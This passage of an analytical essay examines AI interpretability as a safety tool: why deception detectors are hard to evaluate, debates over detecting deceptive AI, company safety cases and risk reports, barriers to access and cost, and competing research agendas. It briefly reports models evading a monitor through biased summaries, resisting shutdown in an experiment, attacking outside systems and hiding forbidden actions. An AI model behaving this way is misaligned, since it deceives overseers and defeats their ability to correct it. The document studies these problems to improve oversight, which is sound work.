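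*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) explains why it is so hard to measure how well a deception detector works. The three researchers, all at Google DeepMind, focus on strategic deception, in which a model systematically tries to cause a false belief to achieve something. Testing a detector requires examples that can be confidently labeled as deceptive or honest, and they argue that these don't yet exist.

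A model's false or misleading answer counts as deception only if the model gives it because of what someone will believe. A poker player bluffs for that reason, but a dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may simply have learned that whining gets the door opened. It is similarly hard to classify a model that was trained to summarise loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favouring some nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavoured backgrounds more critically, which got past the monitor. It may have planned this, or it may have learned a habit of writing harshly about some people. Smith and colleagues expect that it was a habit, but the summaries alone can't show which explanation is right.

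It is often unclear whether a model with a planted fault is planning to deceive. For example, researchers have trained models to misbehave only when a particular phrase appears, and such a model may be responding by reflex. A probe could detect every one of these models and still miss one that plans its deception, because planning may produce different activations from a reflex.

Role-play causes other labelling mistakes. In one scenario from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, the model plays a secret service agent whose president asks whether there has been a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that every document was secure, but it also described its own steady voice and unwavering eyes, as if writing a story. The answer is dishonest by MASK's rules, but Gemini may not have been trying to fool anyone. When Smith and colleagues asked it who would most likely write prompts like those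 in MASK, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and found it very hard to make Gemini drop the claim. In the MASK scenarios, by contrast, telling Gemini to stop role-playing almost always worked. If Gemini believed it was Qwen, it was mistaken rather than lying, and a detector that flagged its answer as a lie would have been wrong.

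Researchers could use the chain of thought to label examples as deceptive, since a written plan to deceive is fairly clear evidence. But a detector tested on those examples might only recognise written plans, and developers most need an internal detector when the model writes nothing down. Researchers could also train a false belief into a model and then teach it to lie about that belief. Smith and colleagues point out that this training sometimes fails to implant the belief. Checking for the belief is harder if the model has also learned not to confess. *Did you lie?* (2026) verifies the beliefs of models trained this way before using them to evaluate lie detectors. This addresses one source of wrong labels, but a lie taught in training may still differ from one that a model comes up with by itself.

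Real incidents are somewhat less artificial, and an agent's actions can contradict what it says, but these incidents are still hard to label. Anthropic first attributed its models' attacks on outside systems largely to a configuration error and later to biased reasoning, even though it had full transcripts and could rerun the models.

Smith and colleagues accept that a detector trained on simple lies might work on strategic ones. But they object that nobody can currently test whether it does, and a company would want evidence before it paused a deployment because of a probe. They add that a probe can only work if deception leaves some consistent trace in the activations. A chess program may often play discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line for another, without any internal representation of them, because it searches for each move separately. Deception in a language model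 could be similar, although they think that exact mechanism is unlikely.

### The 2027 target

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that interpretability could eventually provide a "brain scan" for AI models that would be highly likely to find a wide range of problems, including tendencies to deceive or seek power. He compared testing a model only through its behaviour to trying to find out whether people are terrorists by asking them. He expected such scans to be a key part of how Anthropic tests and deploys its most capable models, and announced a goal for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

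Amodei's forecast was more cautious than his goal. He said he would bet strongly on interpretability becoming a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced models within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. A tool that reliably found nine out of ten kinds of problem would meet the goal even if the kind it missed was strategic deception, in which case a clean result would be no evidence that the model was honest.

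Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, replied in a personal capacity the following month in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. He agreed that behavioural tests have deep flaws, but thought interpretability had equally fundamental ones, such as the errors in its best tools. Researchers can find evidence of a deceptive mechanism, but they can't rule one out unless they know they haven't missed it. He asked whether understanding 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model would be enough.

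A commenter suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out whatever might be hiding in the rest. Others replied that existing explanations account for at most 20–50% of even the small parts of models they address, and that a part researchers seem to understand might still contain something unwanted. Another commenter doubted that internal evidence would persuade other people that a model was deceptive. If that doubt is right, researchers would often need behavioural evidence as well, even for the easier task of confirming a fault.

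Nanda doubts that any method can provide highly reliable safeguards against superintelligence, where "highly reliable" loosely means a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. He recommends combining imperfect methods that make different mistakes. For example, suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and two independent tests each catch half of all hidden objectives. One clean result lowers the chance to 5.3%, and two lower it to 2.7%.

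Nanda and Amodei disagree less than the titles of their essays suggest. Nanda edited his introduction after noticing that Amodei had not quite claimed that interpretability was the only reliable path. He also says he can't predict what large numbers of automated researchers might achieve. In July 2025 he told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that finding deceptive AI "mediumly reliably" would be incredibly helpful.

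Nanda also described to Wiblin a case where his team didn't need interpretability. In an experiment, a model had resisted being shut down, which looked alarming. The researchers read its chain of thought and suspected that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they told it that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing its task, it stopped resisting. Nanda wants safety teams to tell decision-makers when an alarming result is harmless, so that decision-makers will believe their warnings about real dangers.

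In February 2026, Anthropic set a more modest goal for interpretability in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals. In the version preserved in *Previous goals* (2026), Anthropic aimed, by 1 October, to use interpretability when assessing its models' alignment, to provide "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone". Anthropic had high confidence in the other parts of the goal but only moderate confidence in this part, partly because applying the tools to a new model might take longer than the time available before its release.

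Anthropic retired the goal on 19 October. It reported that interpretability had become an important part of its assessments and that all its recent system cards included interpretability evidence. It did not say whether this evidence had revealed anything that behavioural tests had not. It did make a similar comparison for another part of the goal, a review of training data. The review found nothing that existing checks weren't already catching, so Anthropic stopped running it routinely. Making this comparison for interpretability would have shown much more clearly whether Anthropic had met its goal.

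The roadmap that Anthropic (2026) published the same day has five goals, on security, investigating attacks, monitoring its own AI development, and policy, and none of them mentions interpretability. Anthropic redacts parts of the public version and says it is reconsidering its goals for alignment, so it may not have abandoned the 2027 target. But the published results, including those of the auditing game and the Mythos 5 investigation, fall far short of reliably detecting most problems.

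### What the safety claims depend on

Companies increasingly present their reasons for releasing a model as a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The practice comes from safety-critical industries. A good safety case shows which evidence supports which claim, so readers can judge how much of the argument would still hold without a given piece of evidence.

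Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has this kind of structure. Its argument about misalignment has eight main claims, one of which is that severe misalignment that Anthropic doesn't know about, and that affects a model's behaviour across the board, is very unlikely. Anthropic gives four reasons:

- its experience with earlier models
- its experiments with training processes designed to produce misaligned models
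- the particular training that the new models received
- its alignment assessment of those models

Interpretability contributes mainly to the alignment assessment. Suppose that behavioural tests alone would catch half of all hidden objectives, and that internal methods would catch a fifth of those the tests miss. Together they would catch 60%. If a model initially had a 10% chance of having a hidden objective, an assessment that found none would lower that chance to 4.3%, compared with 5.3% using behavioural tests alone. Someone who accepted the claim that a hidden objective is "unlikely" at 4.3% would probably accept it at 5.3% too.

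Internal evidence could matter more for judging whether the other evidence is valid. Anthropic acknowledges, as a limitation of its argument, that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes. In a risk summary for a model released only as a limited preview, Anthropic wrote that it did not think the model could deceive well enough to invalidate its evidence. Any argument that relies heavily on behavioural tests needs a similar assumption, and an internal test with a known detection rate would give an independent reason to believe it. The steering experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5 were an attempt to provide such a reason, but their detection rate was not known.

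The table compares recent safety claims from three companies. Google DeepMind's entry is a research paper on a safeguard. The judgements in the last column are inferences from the other evidence behind each claim.

| Source | Internal evidence | Conclusion | Would it stand without internal evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August 2026 Risk Report | Part of the alignment assessment | Unknown severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Probably, since there are three other lines of argument |
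| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5.5 system card | Included, by Anthropic's account of its recent cards | The risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low | Probably, since the card relies on the Risk Report |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra system card | Activation monitors still under investigation | The chain of thought has become harder to monitor | Yes, since behavioural tests showed it |
| Google DeepMind, study of probes for Gemini | Error rates of the probes | Probes can flag requests for help with cyberattacks at low cost | No |

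Only one conclusion in the table clearly depends on activations, and it concerns a monitor for harmful requests, not whether the model itself has a hidden fault.

Model behaviour prompted the most notable recent change in Anthropic's conclusions. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", explaining that incidents during cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. The few confirmed cases changed the rating but did not prevent the release. Three weeks later, Anthropic also rated the risk for Claude Opus 5.5 as "low".

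Reviewers have tended to accept Anthropic's conclusions more readily than its arguments. METR and one of Anthropic's own teams each reviewed the company's pilot risk report in 2025. Both agreed with its assessment of the level of risk, but Anthropic acknowledges that they doubted some of the reasoning and evidence. Zvi reports a similar verdict from METR on a later Risk Report. Reviewers who doubt parts of an argument but accept its conclusion presumably have other reasons for accepting it, so one more piece of internal evidence is less likely to change their minds.

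In November 2026, Anthropic wrote that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it", as Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*. A safety claim that relies on a probe is likewise limited by how sound the probe is.

### Who decides, and by what rule

Better evidence would affect a release only if the people in charge were willing to act on it. According to *All the Lab's AI Safety Plans 2025 Edition* (2025), a Safety Advisory Group at OpenAI evaluates models and reports to the company's leadership and a board committee. At Google DeepMind, internal councils review the response when a model reaches an alert threshold. OpenAI (2026) said in May that its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it manages the most serious risks, remained the foundation of its approach.

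Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 to require a strong argument that a model is safe. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi objects that the policy has no mechanism to block a release and that Anthropic decides for itself whether its argument is strong enough. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, he similarly objects that the risk ratings are ultimately "a function of vibes", though he tentatively agrees that the misalignment risk of Mythos 5.2 is low.

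An inconvenient test result is easy to explain away unless someone decides beforehand what result would justify delaying a release. This is true of behavioural evidence too, but it is a particular problem for new kinds of test, such as those based on interpretability. People have some idea of what to do when a model sabotages its developer's code, but much less idea of what to do when a probe for deception is active on 3% of a model's answers, especially if the probe is also active on fiction.

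Companies can also delay a model without finding anything wrong with it. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the start of training for its next generation of models from November to January. The company wanted to improve its protection of model weights and its alignment standards first. According to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* (2026), he called the decision a precaution and said that no incident or well-founded concern had prompted it. Training had not begun, so researchers had no activations from these models to examine.

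## Costs, access and incentives that keep tools out of use

Anyone who has a model's weights can compute its activations, but most engineers who build products on the leading models don't have the weights. Those who do must still pay for the computation, repeat the work for each new model, learn specialised skills and find someone who will act on the result.

Orgad and colleagues argue that such barriers reinforce one another. Researchers get little credit for the practical use of their methods, so they seldom test for it. Few people then adopt the methods, and researchers get little feedback that could improve them.

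### Access to the weights

Most interpretability methods need a model's weights and activations, so outside researchers can use them freely only on open-weight models. Orgad and colleagues point out that safety worries are a common motive for interpretability research, but the models that cause the most worry are often proprietary.

Suppose an insurer builds a claims assistant on a commercial model, and the assistant sometimes invents policy terms. The insurer can rewrite the prompt, test the assistant on old claims, and have a second model check each answer against the policy. Some providers also let customers fine-tune a model. But the insurer can't train a probe on the model's activations, steer them or make an attribution graph, because the provider's interface doesn't give it access to the model's internals.

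A company without access to a commercial model's activations could run an open model on the same conversations and train a probe on the open model's activations. This might work for spotting a harmful request, because the evidence is in the text. It wouldn't show whether the commercial model was guessing when it wrote a policy term, because the probe would only be reading the open model's activations.

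Many people who build AI products are in the insurer's position. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) is based on interviews with 19 practitioners, including designers and marketing professionals, who prompt existing models and integrate them into products. They can't use a better SAE unless the model provider builds a product from it. A provider could, for example, return a probe's score with each answer, but attackers could then reword their requests until the score fell.

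The insurer could also switch to an open-weight model. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) names Llama 4, Qwen and DeepSeek as models whose developers have released at least some details, but reports that competition is making companies more secretive overall. A business would usually choose a model for its quality and price, and rarely for access to its activations.

### What outside auditors get

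Outside auditors have a stronger case for access than ordinary customers, but usually get little more. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that evaluators rarely, if ever, get access to a model's internals and that developers decide what access to give. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes some recent improvement, including access to the chain of thought. Auditors also get little time. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute each had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5.

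Companies have reasons to limit outside evaluators' access to their models. Charnock and colleagues explain that even the probabilities a model assigns to its next words can reveal details of its size and design. Evaluators who work for several companies might also carry knowledge from one to another, and supervising them takes up staff time. The researchers think companies can manage most of these risks, for instance by letting auditors run certain white-box analyses through a restricted interface without giving them the weights.

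The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI says companies should give evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. Charnock and colleagues believe that black-box access with minimal information matches the code's "best practice" standard, and that white-box access matches what the code calls "more innovative". If they are right, a company can follow the code without giving evaluators access to its models' activations.

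How much auditors lose depends on what they are looking for. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) used small neural networks to simulate auditors. They varied how much of a model each auditor could see, how many queries it could make and how large its network was.

| Auditor's task | Models audited | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how differently a model treats two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | More queries and a larger network |
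| Detect whether a developer swapped in the answer to a different input | 1,500 small classifiers | Access to internals, especially early layers |
| Detect lies | Four open language models | Access to one hidden layer |

Access to more layers helped little in detecting lies, and didn't always help with unfamiliar kinds of lie. A company that refuses to share its weights could therefore give auditors activations from one layer and still provide most of the benefit for lie detection. But the simulated auditors learned from labelled lies, so real auditors would still face the difficulty of labelling strategic deception, discussed in the previous section. Better methods might also get more out of the same access, so the results are a minimum for what auditors could achieve with it.

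Goyal and colleagues cite the outside inquiry into the Hugging Face breach as an example of limited authority. The investigators had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. Better interpretability tools would not have changed those terms.

### Computing and storage

A developer's own engineers can compute any activation they want, but they can't keep them all. Llama 3.3 70B, the open model used in AuditBench, has 80 layers and computes 8,192 numbers per layer for each token. At 2 bytes per number, this comes to

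$$80 \times 8{,}192 \times 2 = 1{,}310{,}720 \text{ bytes}$$

or about 1.3 megabytes for a token that is typically about four characters long.

| What the company saves | Per token | Per trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| The text | about 4 bytes | about 4 terabytes |
| One probe score | 2 bytes | 2 terabytes |
| Activations from one layer | about 16 kilobytes | about 16 petabytes |
| Activations from all layers | about 1.3 megabytes | about 1.3 exabytes |

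An exabyte is a million terabytes, so the activations take up more than 300,000 times as much space as the text. A monitor that covers all the traffic therefore has to compute its score while the model is running and discard the activations. This is practical for probes because they need very little computation.

A company can't apply a new probe to old traffic unless it runs the saved text through the model again. A model with 70 billion weights needs about 140 billion operations per token, or two per weight. If one chip performs 400 trillion operations a second, reprocessing a trillion tokens would take about 97,000 chip-hours, and a 1% sample would take about 1,000. A large developer could afford to reprocess the sample, but only if its privacy commitments had allowed it to keep the text.

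Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) need much more computation than probes because each feature has its own direction. Computing the strengths of a million features at one layer would take about 16 billion operations per token, or 12% of what the model needs. With 16 million features, the SAE would need nearly twice as much computation as the model. Engineers can justify running an SAE on selected transcripts, but hardly on every conversation.

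### Starting again with each model

A probe works only with the model whose activations it was trained on. The imaginary model in the first section had a cat direction of [0.8, 0, 0.35]. A new model might represent a text about cats as [0.1, 0.9, 0]. The old probe would score that text 0.08 and classify it as not about cats, even if the new model processed texts about cats correctly.

Replacing a simple probe is easy because engineers can reuse the labelled examples. Running 10,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each through a model the size of Llama 3.3 70B would take one chip about an hour. Engineers would then have to choose a new threshold and repeat the tests.

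More elaborate tools take more work to rebuild for each new model. Engineers have to train a new sparse autoencoder (SAE) and label its features again. The old labels may not carry over, since even two SAEs trained on the same model can share fewer than half their features. A natural language autoencoder requires training two modified copies of the new model. New models can also follow each other quickly, as when Anthropic published system cards for two sets of models three weeks apart in September 2026.

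This is a particular problem for outside auditors. With less than a week, they could not train most of these tools even if they had the model's weights. The developer would have to supply its own tools, and the auditors would need time to check that the tools worked.

Published research often gives engineers little idea whether a method will work on the next model. Orgad and colleagues complain that many studies use small models and simplified tasks, such as predicting a single token, and don't test whether the results hold for other model designs.

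### Expertise

Orgad and colleagues also say that interpretability methods require a deep understanding of a model's internals and familiarity with specialised software, which people outside the field often lack. Outsiders rarely adopt these methods, especially when something simpler is available.

*From Discovery to Adoption* (Ashtari et al., 2023) studied 18 practitioners who worked with text data at a large technology company. Their tasks varied, but they had nearly identical difficulties with interpretability methods, which came from deciding what question to ask, having to investigate with other people, and lacking standard practices across teams. In a follow-up with seven practitioners, the researchers concluded that even self-described experts were "perpetual intermediates" who would benefit from regular teaching as they worked. A single training course is therefore unlikely to solve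 the problem. Easier software is also unlikely to solve it, because practitioners would still have to decide what question to ask.

Practitioners tend to adopt less demanding methods. *How do ML practitioners perceive explainability?*, based on interviews with 14 practitioners at 11 companies, found frequent use of two methods, SHAP and LIME. Both estimate how much each part of an input contributed to a prediction, and can do so by changing the input and observing the output, without examining the model's internals. The practitioners also often mentioned that they lacked standard approaches and that results were hard to communicate to people without technical training.

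### An owner for the result

An interpretability researcher who traces a fault to the training data may not be allowed to change that data, and the team that can change it may have a deadline. *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (Hong, Hullman and Bertini, 2020) found that people in different roles share interpretability work in companies, so a result often has to pass from one person to another before anyone acts on it.

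*Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019) suggests that explanations get used most when no handover is needed. The study drew on interviews with about 50 people at roughly 30 organisations. About 20 were data scientists who didn't yet use explanation tools, and the rest described how their organisations used them. The systems, which did things like predicting loan repayment and detecting malicious reviews, were very different from today's language models.

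Bhatt and colleagues found that the most common users of explanations were the engineers who built the models, who used them to find bugs they could then fix themselves. Few organisations showed explanations to the people affected by a decision, partly because some explanations were slow to compute or could reveal private data. Organisations also lacked a way to decide why they wanted an explanation. Senior managers sometimes promoted explanations, but in some cases this became a formality.

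Finance was different because regulation required an internal audit of every deployed model. Risk and legal teams had to review the models, so explanations always had an audience. AI companies also have groups that review models before release, but the published safety frameworks described earlier don't require those groups to act on evidence from activations.

*Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 34 researchers and practitioners about the difficulties they had encountered when using methods for explaining models.

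| Difficulty | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Checking the quality of an explanation | 44.1% |
| Understanding the results or explaining them to end users | 44.1% |
| Fitting the method into existing work | 38.2% |
| Computing resources or data | 29.4% |
| Choosing the method's settings | 26.5% |
| Choosing a method | 23.5% |
| Finding a ready-made implementation | 11.8% |

In a survey of 34 people, more respondents had trouble checking, explaining and integrating results than with computing or data. But only six worked in industry, and only four had used mechanistic interpretability. The survey also can't show how many people were stopped by a lack of access to model weights, because all the respondents had managed to use some method. About three-quarters said the methods had helped them moderately or significantly, so the difficulties did not always prevent the methods from being useful.

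Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that many methods show users something about a model without specifying what users can change or who may change it. A developer who sees a fault in an explanation might retrain the model, but a doctor who notices the same fault may have no authority to do so.

### What researchers are rewarded for

Academic publishing gives researchers little reason to design their methods with such users in mind. Orgad and colleagues say that a new method can get a paper accepted without any demonstration of its use, and that reviewers may dismiss practical work as "merely engineering". Interpretability also lacks agreed benchmarks that would make a useful method easy to recognise.

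At the 2025 workshop on Actionable Interpretability, 21.8% of submitted papers had at least one reviewer who flagged them as insufficiently actionable. This figure is hard to interpret. If each paper had three reviewers who judged independently, the complaint would need to appear in only about 8% of reviews to produce that figure. The workshop may also have attracted unusually practical papers, or its theme may have made reviewers unusually strict.

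The other workshop, held in 2023, asked specifically for applications. In *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods*, Srinivas (2026) recalls that he and the other organisers were surprised by how few they received. They wondered whether the useful work was happening unseen in industry, which was one reason for the survey of 34 people. Only six respondents came from industry, too few to settle that question.

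Moshkovitz and colleagues also had a language model classify 617 papers on explaining models from three leading machine-learning conferences. About 77% presented a new method as their main contribution, and only 11% reported a study with human users. Yet 76% claimed to demonstrate a concrete benefit, such as finding bugs or improving performance. The language model recorded only what the papers claimed, and it agreed with the researchers on 88% of a small sample of answers. Most researchers in the field seem to try to show that their work is useful, but they seldom test it with its intended users.

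Interpretability research looks more influential when measured by citations. *From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) analysed 185,384 papers connected to two major conferences on language processing and surveyed 138 people in the field. Most citations of interpretability and analysis papers came from work on other subjects. The most influential of these papers were cited mainly as background, less often for their methods, and least often to compare results.

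Some citations were more than background. Mosbach and colleagues also examined papers on other subjects that had been automatically labelled as strongly influenced by one of the ten most-cited interpretability and analysis papers. More than a third of them proposed new methods, which is evidence against the claim that interpretability and analysis work never leads to improvements. However, 28 of the 50 most-cited papers on other subjects were not strongly influenced by any such work.

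Those results cover more than interpretability in the sense used here, because Mosbach and colleagues included studies of how models behave. One of their examples of influence is bias-reduction methods that cite datasets for measuring stereotypes, and those datasets can be used without looking inside a model. Their survey is also a poor guide to industry, since only one respondent was an industry practitioner who wasn't a researcher. Among all respondents, 31% thought interpretability and analysis work was unimportant for engineering large language models, the highest share for any of the five areas they were asked about.

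### What better tools would change

Better tools could remove much of the technical burden. An SAE that needed less computation could cover more traffic, and a method that transferred between models would save weeks of work before each release. Tools that describe activations in words could reduce the expertise needed to read the results. Someone would still have to check the descriptions, and a beginner may find it harder to question a fluent description with a false detail than a list of numbers.

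An insurer without access to a model's weights would gain nothing directly from even a perfect tool. Such a tool also wouldn't give a researcher the authority to delay a release or change another team's data. Companies can grant that authority with the tools they already have, by naming someone to receive each kind of finding and deciding beforehand what that person may do. Probes for harmful requests show that this can work, since a flag leads directly to a blocked response or a closer check.

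Better tools might indirectly improve outside auditors' access to proprietary models. A company can easily refuse to share activations while nobody can show what an auditor would find in them. Charnock and colleagues expect that the standards for appropriate access may change over time. If auditors regularly found serious faults in open-weight models that black-box tests had missed, regulators would have a stronger reason to ask for the same access to proprietary ones. Open-weight models are therefore a good place to gather evidence, although success on them wouldn't guarantee that the tools would work on the most capable proprietary models.

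## Competing proposals for making interpretability useful

Interpretability researchers can choose what to study and how to judge the results, although they can't give themselves the authority to delay a release. The teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both moved towards work that could help with safety soon. Some researchers think this shift gives up too much, and some critics would have spent the effort on something else from the start.

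### Google DeepMind's proxy tasks

Google DeepMind's team used to aim to reverse-engineer networks more or less completely. According to Wiblin, Nanda, who leads the team, now thinks the most ambitious version of this project is probably dead. The team concedes in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it is, strictly speaking, giving up on complete reverse-engineering. It says its real goal is to make advanced AI go well, and that it can make more progress towards that in other ways.

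Each project now needs a "North Star", a goal that matters for safety, such as catching a future model that schemes against its developer. The researchers can't study future models yet, so they choose a proxy task on a current model. Success on that task would suggest progress toward the goal.

The Google DeepMind team's main example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic wanted to be able to trust alignment tests, so it suppressed the model's awareness of being tested and observed how its behaviour changed. The Google DeepMind team says that a year earlier it would have expected sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to make this kind of steering easier, but in the audit SAEs did not beat simpler steering methods. The team doesn't know what would work better, and sees no way to find out except by trying methods on tasks like this one.

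They also advise spending a few days on simple methods before trying anything elaborate. One such method is prefilling, in which a researcher writes the first words of the model's answer, such as "My secret plan is", and lets the model continue. Prefilling was one of the best ways to extract secret knowledge from a model, and it doesn't require reading activations. Simple methods are also easier to maintain, because each extra step adds settings to choose and places for bugs.

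The blogger Yogesh objects in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* that this kind of competition selects methods for their scores, whether or not they help anyone understand how the model works. Interpretability methods take extra work that black-box methods don't, but researchers judge both by the same scores. Suppose a probe catches 95% of cheating, while a slower method catches 90% and also shows which training reward encouraged the cheating. The probe would score higher on a detection benchmark, but the slower method would be more useful to an engineer who wanted to fix the training.

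Google DeepMind's team responds to this sort of worry by arguing that a proxy task can measure understanding. In the auditing game, for example, players had to discover why a model behaved as it did. A task can also be to test a single prediction, such as that changing a certain internal step will change a certain answer. The team considers comparisons with baselines crucial for a new method, but for a finding about a model it mainly wants a prediction that could have turned out false.

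This answers much of the objection, as long as researchers choose such tasks. They will be tempted to settle for detection scores, which are much easier to produce than a good auditing game. Yogesh also argues that natural language autoencoders fail both as explanations and as monitors, because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a description, and the description may be made up. This is too harsh, because the descriptions helped agents find a hidden motive in the auditing game, which is a test of understanding, even though they contain false claims.

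The team has kept some of its older programme. It still values SAEs for discovering things nobody has specified, and it gives high priority to better methods when the standard ones have failed on a good task. It describes reverse-engineering as one bet among many and would welcome a complex method that verifiably worked.

### Anthropic's shorter horizon

Anthropic's team announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. The team had mainly aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. According to Lindsey, it now focuses more on research that is likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its priorities include monitoring misalignment that a model doesn't put into words and finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour.

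Lindsey argues partly from demand: models have attacked real systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, so the company has to find out why and explain it to the public. But this need doesn't guarantee that the tools are ready. The internal evidence in the Mythos 5 investigation was inconclusive, and a team always busy with the latest incident might never do the slower work that would make the next investigation more conclusive. The new plan makes some allowance for this, since the team has kept basic research on how models think and how training generalises, and now studies models at several levels of abstraction.

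Lindsey and Google DeepMind's team disagree more about how far curiosity should guide research. Lindsey's group, which had five members in late 2025, tends to start with an odd behaviour or an interesting question and try whatever comes to mind until it has an explanation. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not much help during the research. Google DeepMind's team calls the group unusually successful but recommends tighter limits for most people. It suggests exploring for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, and then showing that the resulting insight helps with some task. If it doesn't, the team advises normally dropping the project, or extending it once at most.

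### The case for curiosity

At a workshop in December 2025, the organisers asked David Bau, an interpretability researcher, for his opinion of Google DeepMind's new approach. In his reply, *In Defense of Curiosity*, Bau (2025) compares interpretability today with Murano, the centre of Venetian glassmaking, during its transformation in the seventeenth century. Orgad and colleagues cite the essay when they acknowledge that foundational work may eventually lead to practical use.

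A commenter on Google DeepMind's post, whom another commenter calls Richard, argues that it is nearly impossible to predict how the most important breakthroughs will be useful. He imagines Newton or Darwin trying to predict how mechanics or evolution would change the world before they had invented the theory, and considering only plans that would work within ten years. He thinks much of a generation of AI safety researchers has settled for modest reductions in risk. He wants younger researchers to know they could aim for a real science of intelligence, so that they don't give up on it without considering it.

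Newton and Darwin are weaker evidence for open-ended research than they seem, because people remember the successes. To know whether such research pays off, we would also have to count the curious people who found nothing useful. Steam engines are a more balanced example. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* notes that they worked long before anyone understood the underlying mechanics, and that the effort to understand them led to thermodynamics.

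One commenter replied to Richard that the vast majority of progress comes from modest improvements, so people who think such improvements can succeed should usually prefer them. Another pointed out that curiosity also drove much of the AI research that created the danger. Richard answered that early AI researchers were trying to understand thinking, but the field later put this aside to improve measurable scores. He admitted that such an explanation is easy to construct afterwards.

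Google DeepMind's team accepts that undirected research might produce the most important insights, and its members disagree about how much of it there should be. The team argues only that the field does too much of it now, because many researchers find it the most appealing kind of work. It also admits that the balance is hard to judge.

### A new argument for understanding whole networks

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire published an essay arguing that people can already understand most neurons in large models. When a neuron seemed to respond to several unrelated things, researchers usually attributed this to superposition, in which a network uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts because those concepts rarely occur together. Cammarata helped propose that explanation but now thinks he and others misread the evidence.

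One well-known neuron in an image model responds to foxes' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata thinks it detects pointed shapes. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, it also responds to cats' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Zvi's *I Can See Everything* quotes several other examples from Cammarata. In a language model, a neuron that mostly responded to "pr" also responded to seemingly random strings in web addresses, which turned out to be encoded "pr" words. Another neuron at first detected the letters "iy", then also responded to "diy", and eventually to the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

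Cammarata estimates that about 70% of the neurons in a random sample of 500 from GPT-2 XL, an early language model, have one main meaning. For the newer Qwen3-32B, his preliminary estimate is roughly 90%, with only 2–4% not yet understood. The Qwen estimate counts each neuron's positive and negative sides separately. In 2023, while at OpenAI, he could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. Zvi warns that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable.

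Cammarata argues that a whole network may be easier to understand than just the parts that matter most for safety. Explaining one neuron limits what the connected neurons could mean, much as each answer in a crossword helps with the others. An auditor looking for deception could then work from a nearly complete map instead of searching for one vague concept among unexplained neurons. He suggests this might be most of what researchers need, but calls that idea highly speculative.

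The Information reports that some OpenAI employees treated the essay as a historic moment and that Altman took a particular interest in Cammarata's work. Interpretability researchers were calmer. Nanda objected that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does without ever understanding all of it. In his example, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active at the same time as a neuron for socks. A network with a million neurons has about 500 billion pairs, so nobody could check every combination.

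If Cammarata is right about the crossword, a map of the connections might show which combinations the model uses. But his published percentages measure how many neurons have a recognisable meaning, not what those neurons do together. People who look hard enough for a single meaning may also find one that isn't there. The pool tables and the dobermann help guard against this because they could show that the label "pointed shapes" is wrong.

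### Stricter standards

Orgad and colleagues argue that interpretability has plenty of methods but lacks criteria for success. They propose a six-step checklist, applied here to a hypothetical team that wants to reduce flattery.

| Step | What the team might do |
|---|---|
| Define a clear goal | Reduce flattery by a customer-service model |
| Identify the audience | Address the engineers who choose its training data |
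| Propose a concrete action | Remove the examples that a probe scores highest for flattery |
| Test the action | Retrain the model without them and measure the change |
| Use a realistic setting | Repeat the test on a large model with real conversations |
| Judge the result | Compare it with prompting and fine-tuning, and check that other abilities have not suffered |

They think this would make findings more reliable as well as more useful, because an application can show that an insight reflects the model's real behaviour and not an artefact of the analysis. One of their examples uses influence functions, which estimate how much each training example helps or harms a model. In 2025, Agia and colleagues used them to identify harmful demonstrations in a robot's training data, then achieved state-of-the-art results with 33% of the original data.

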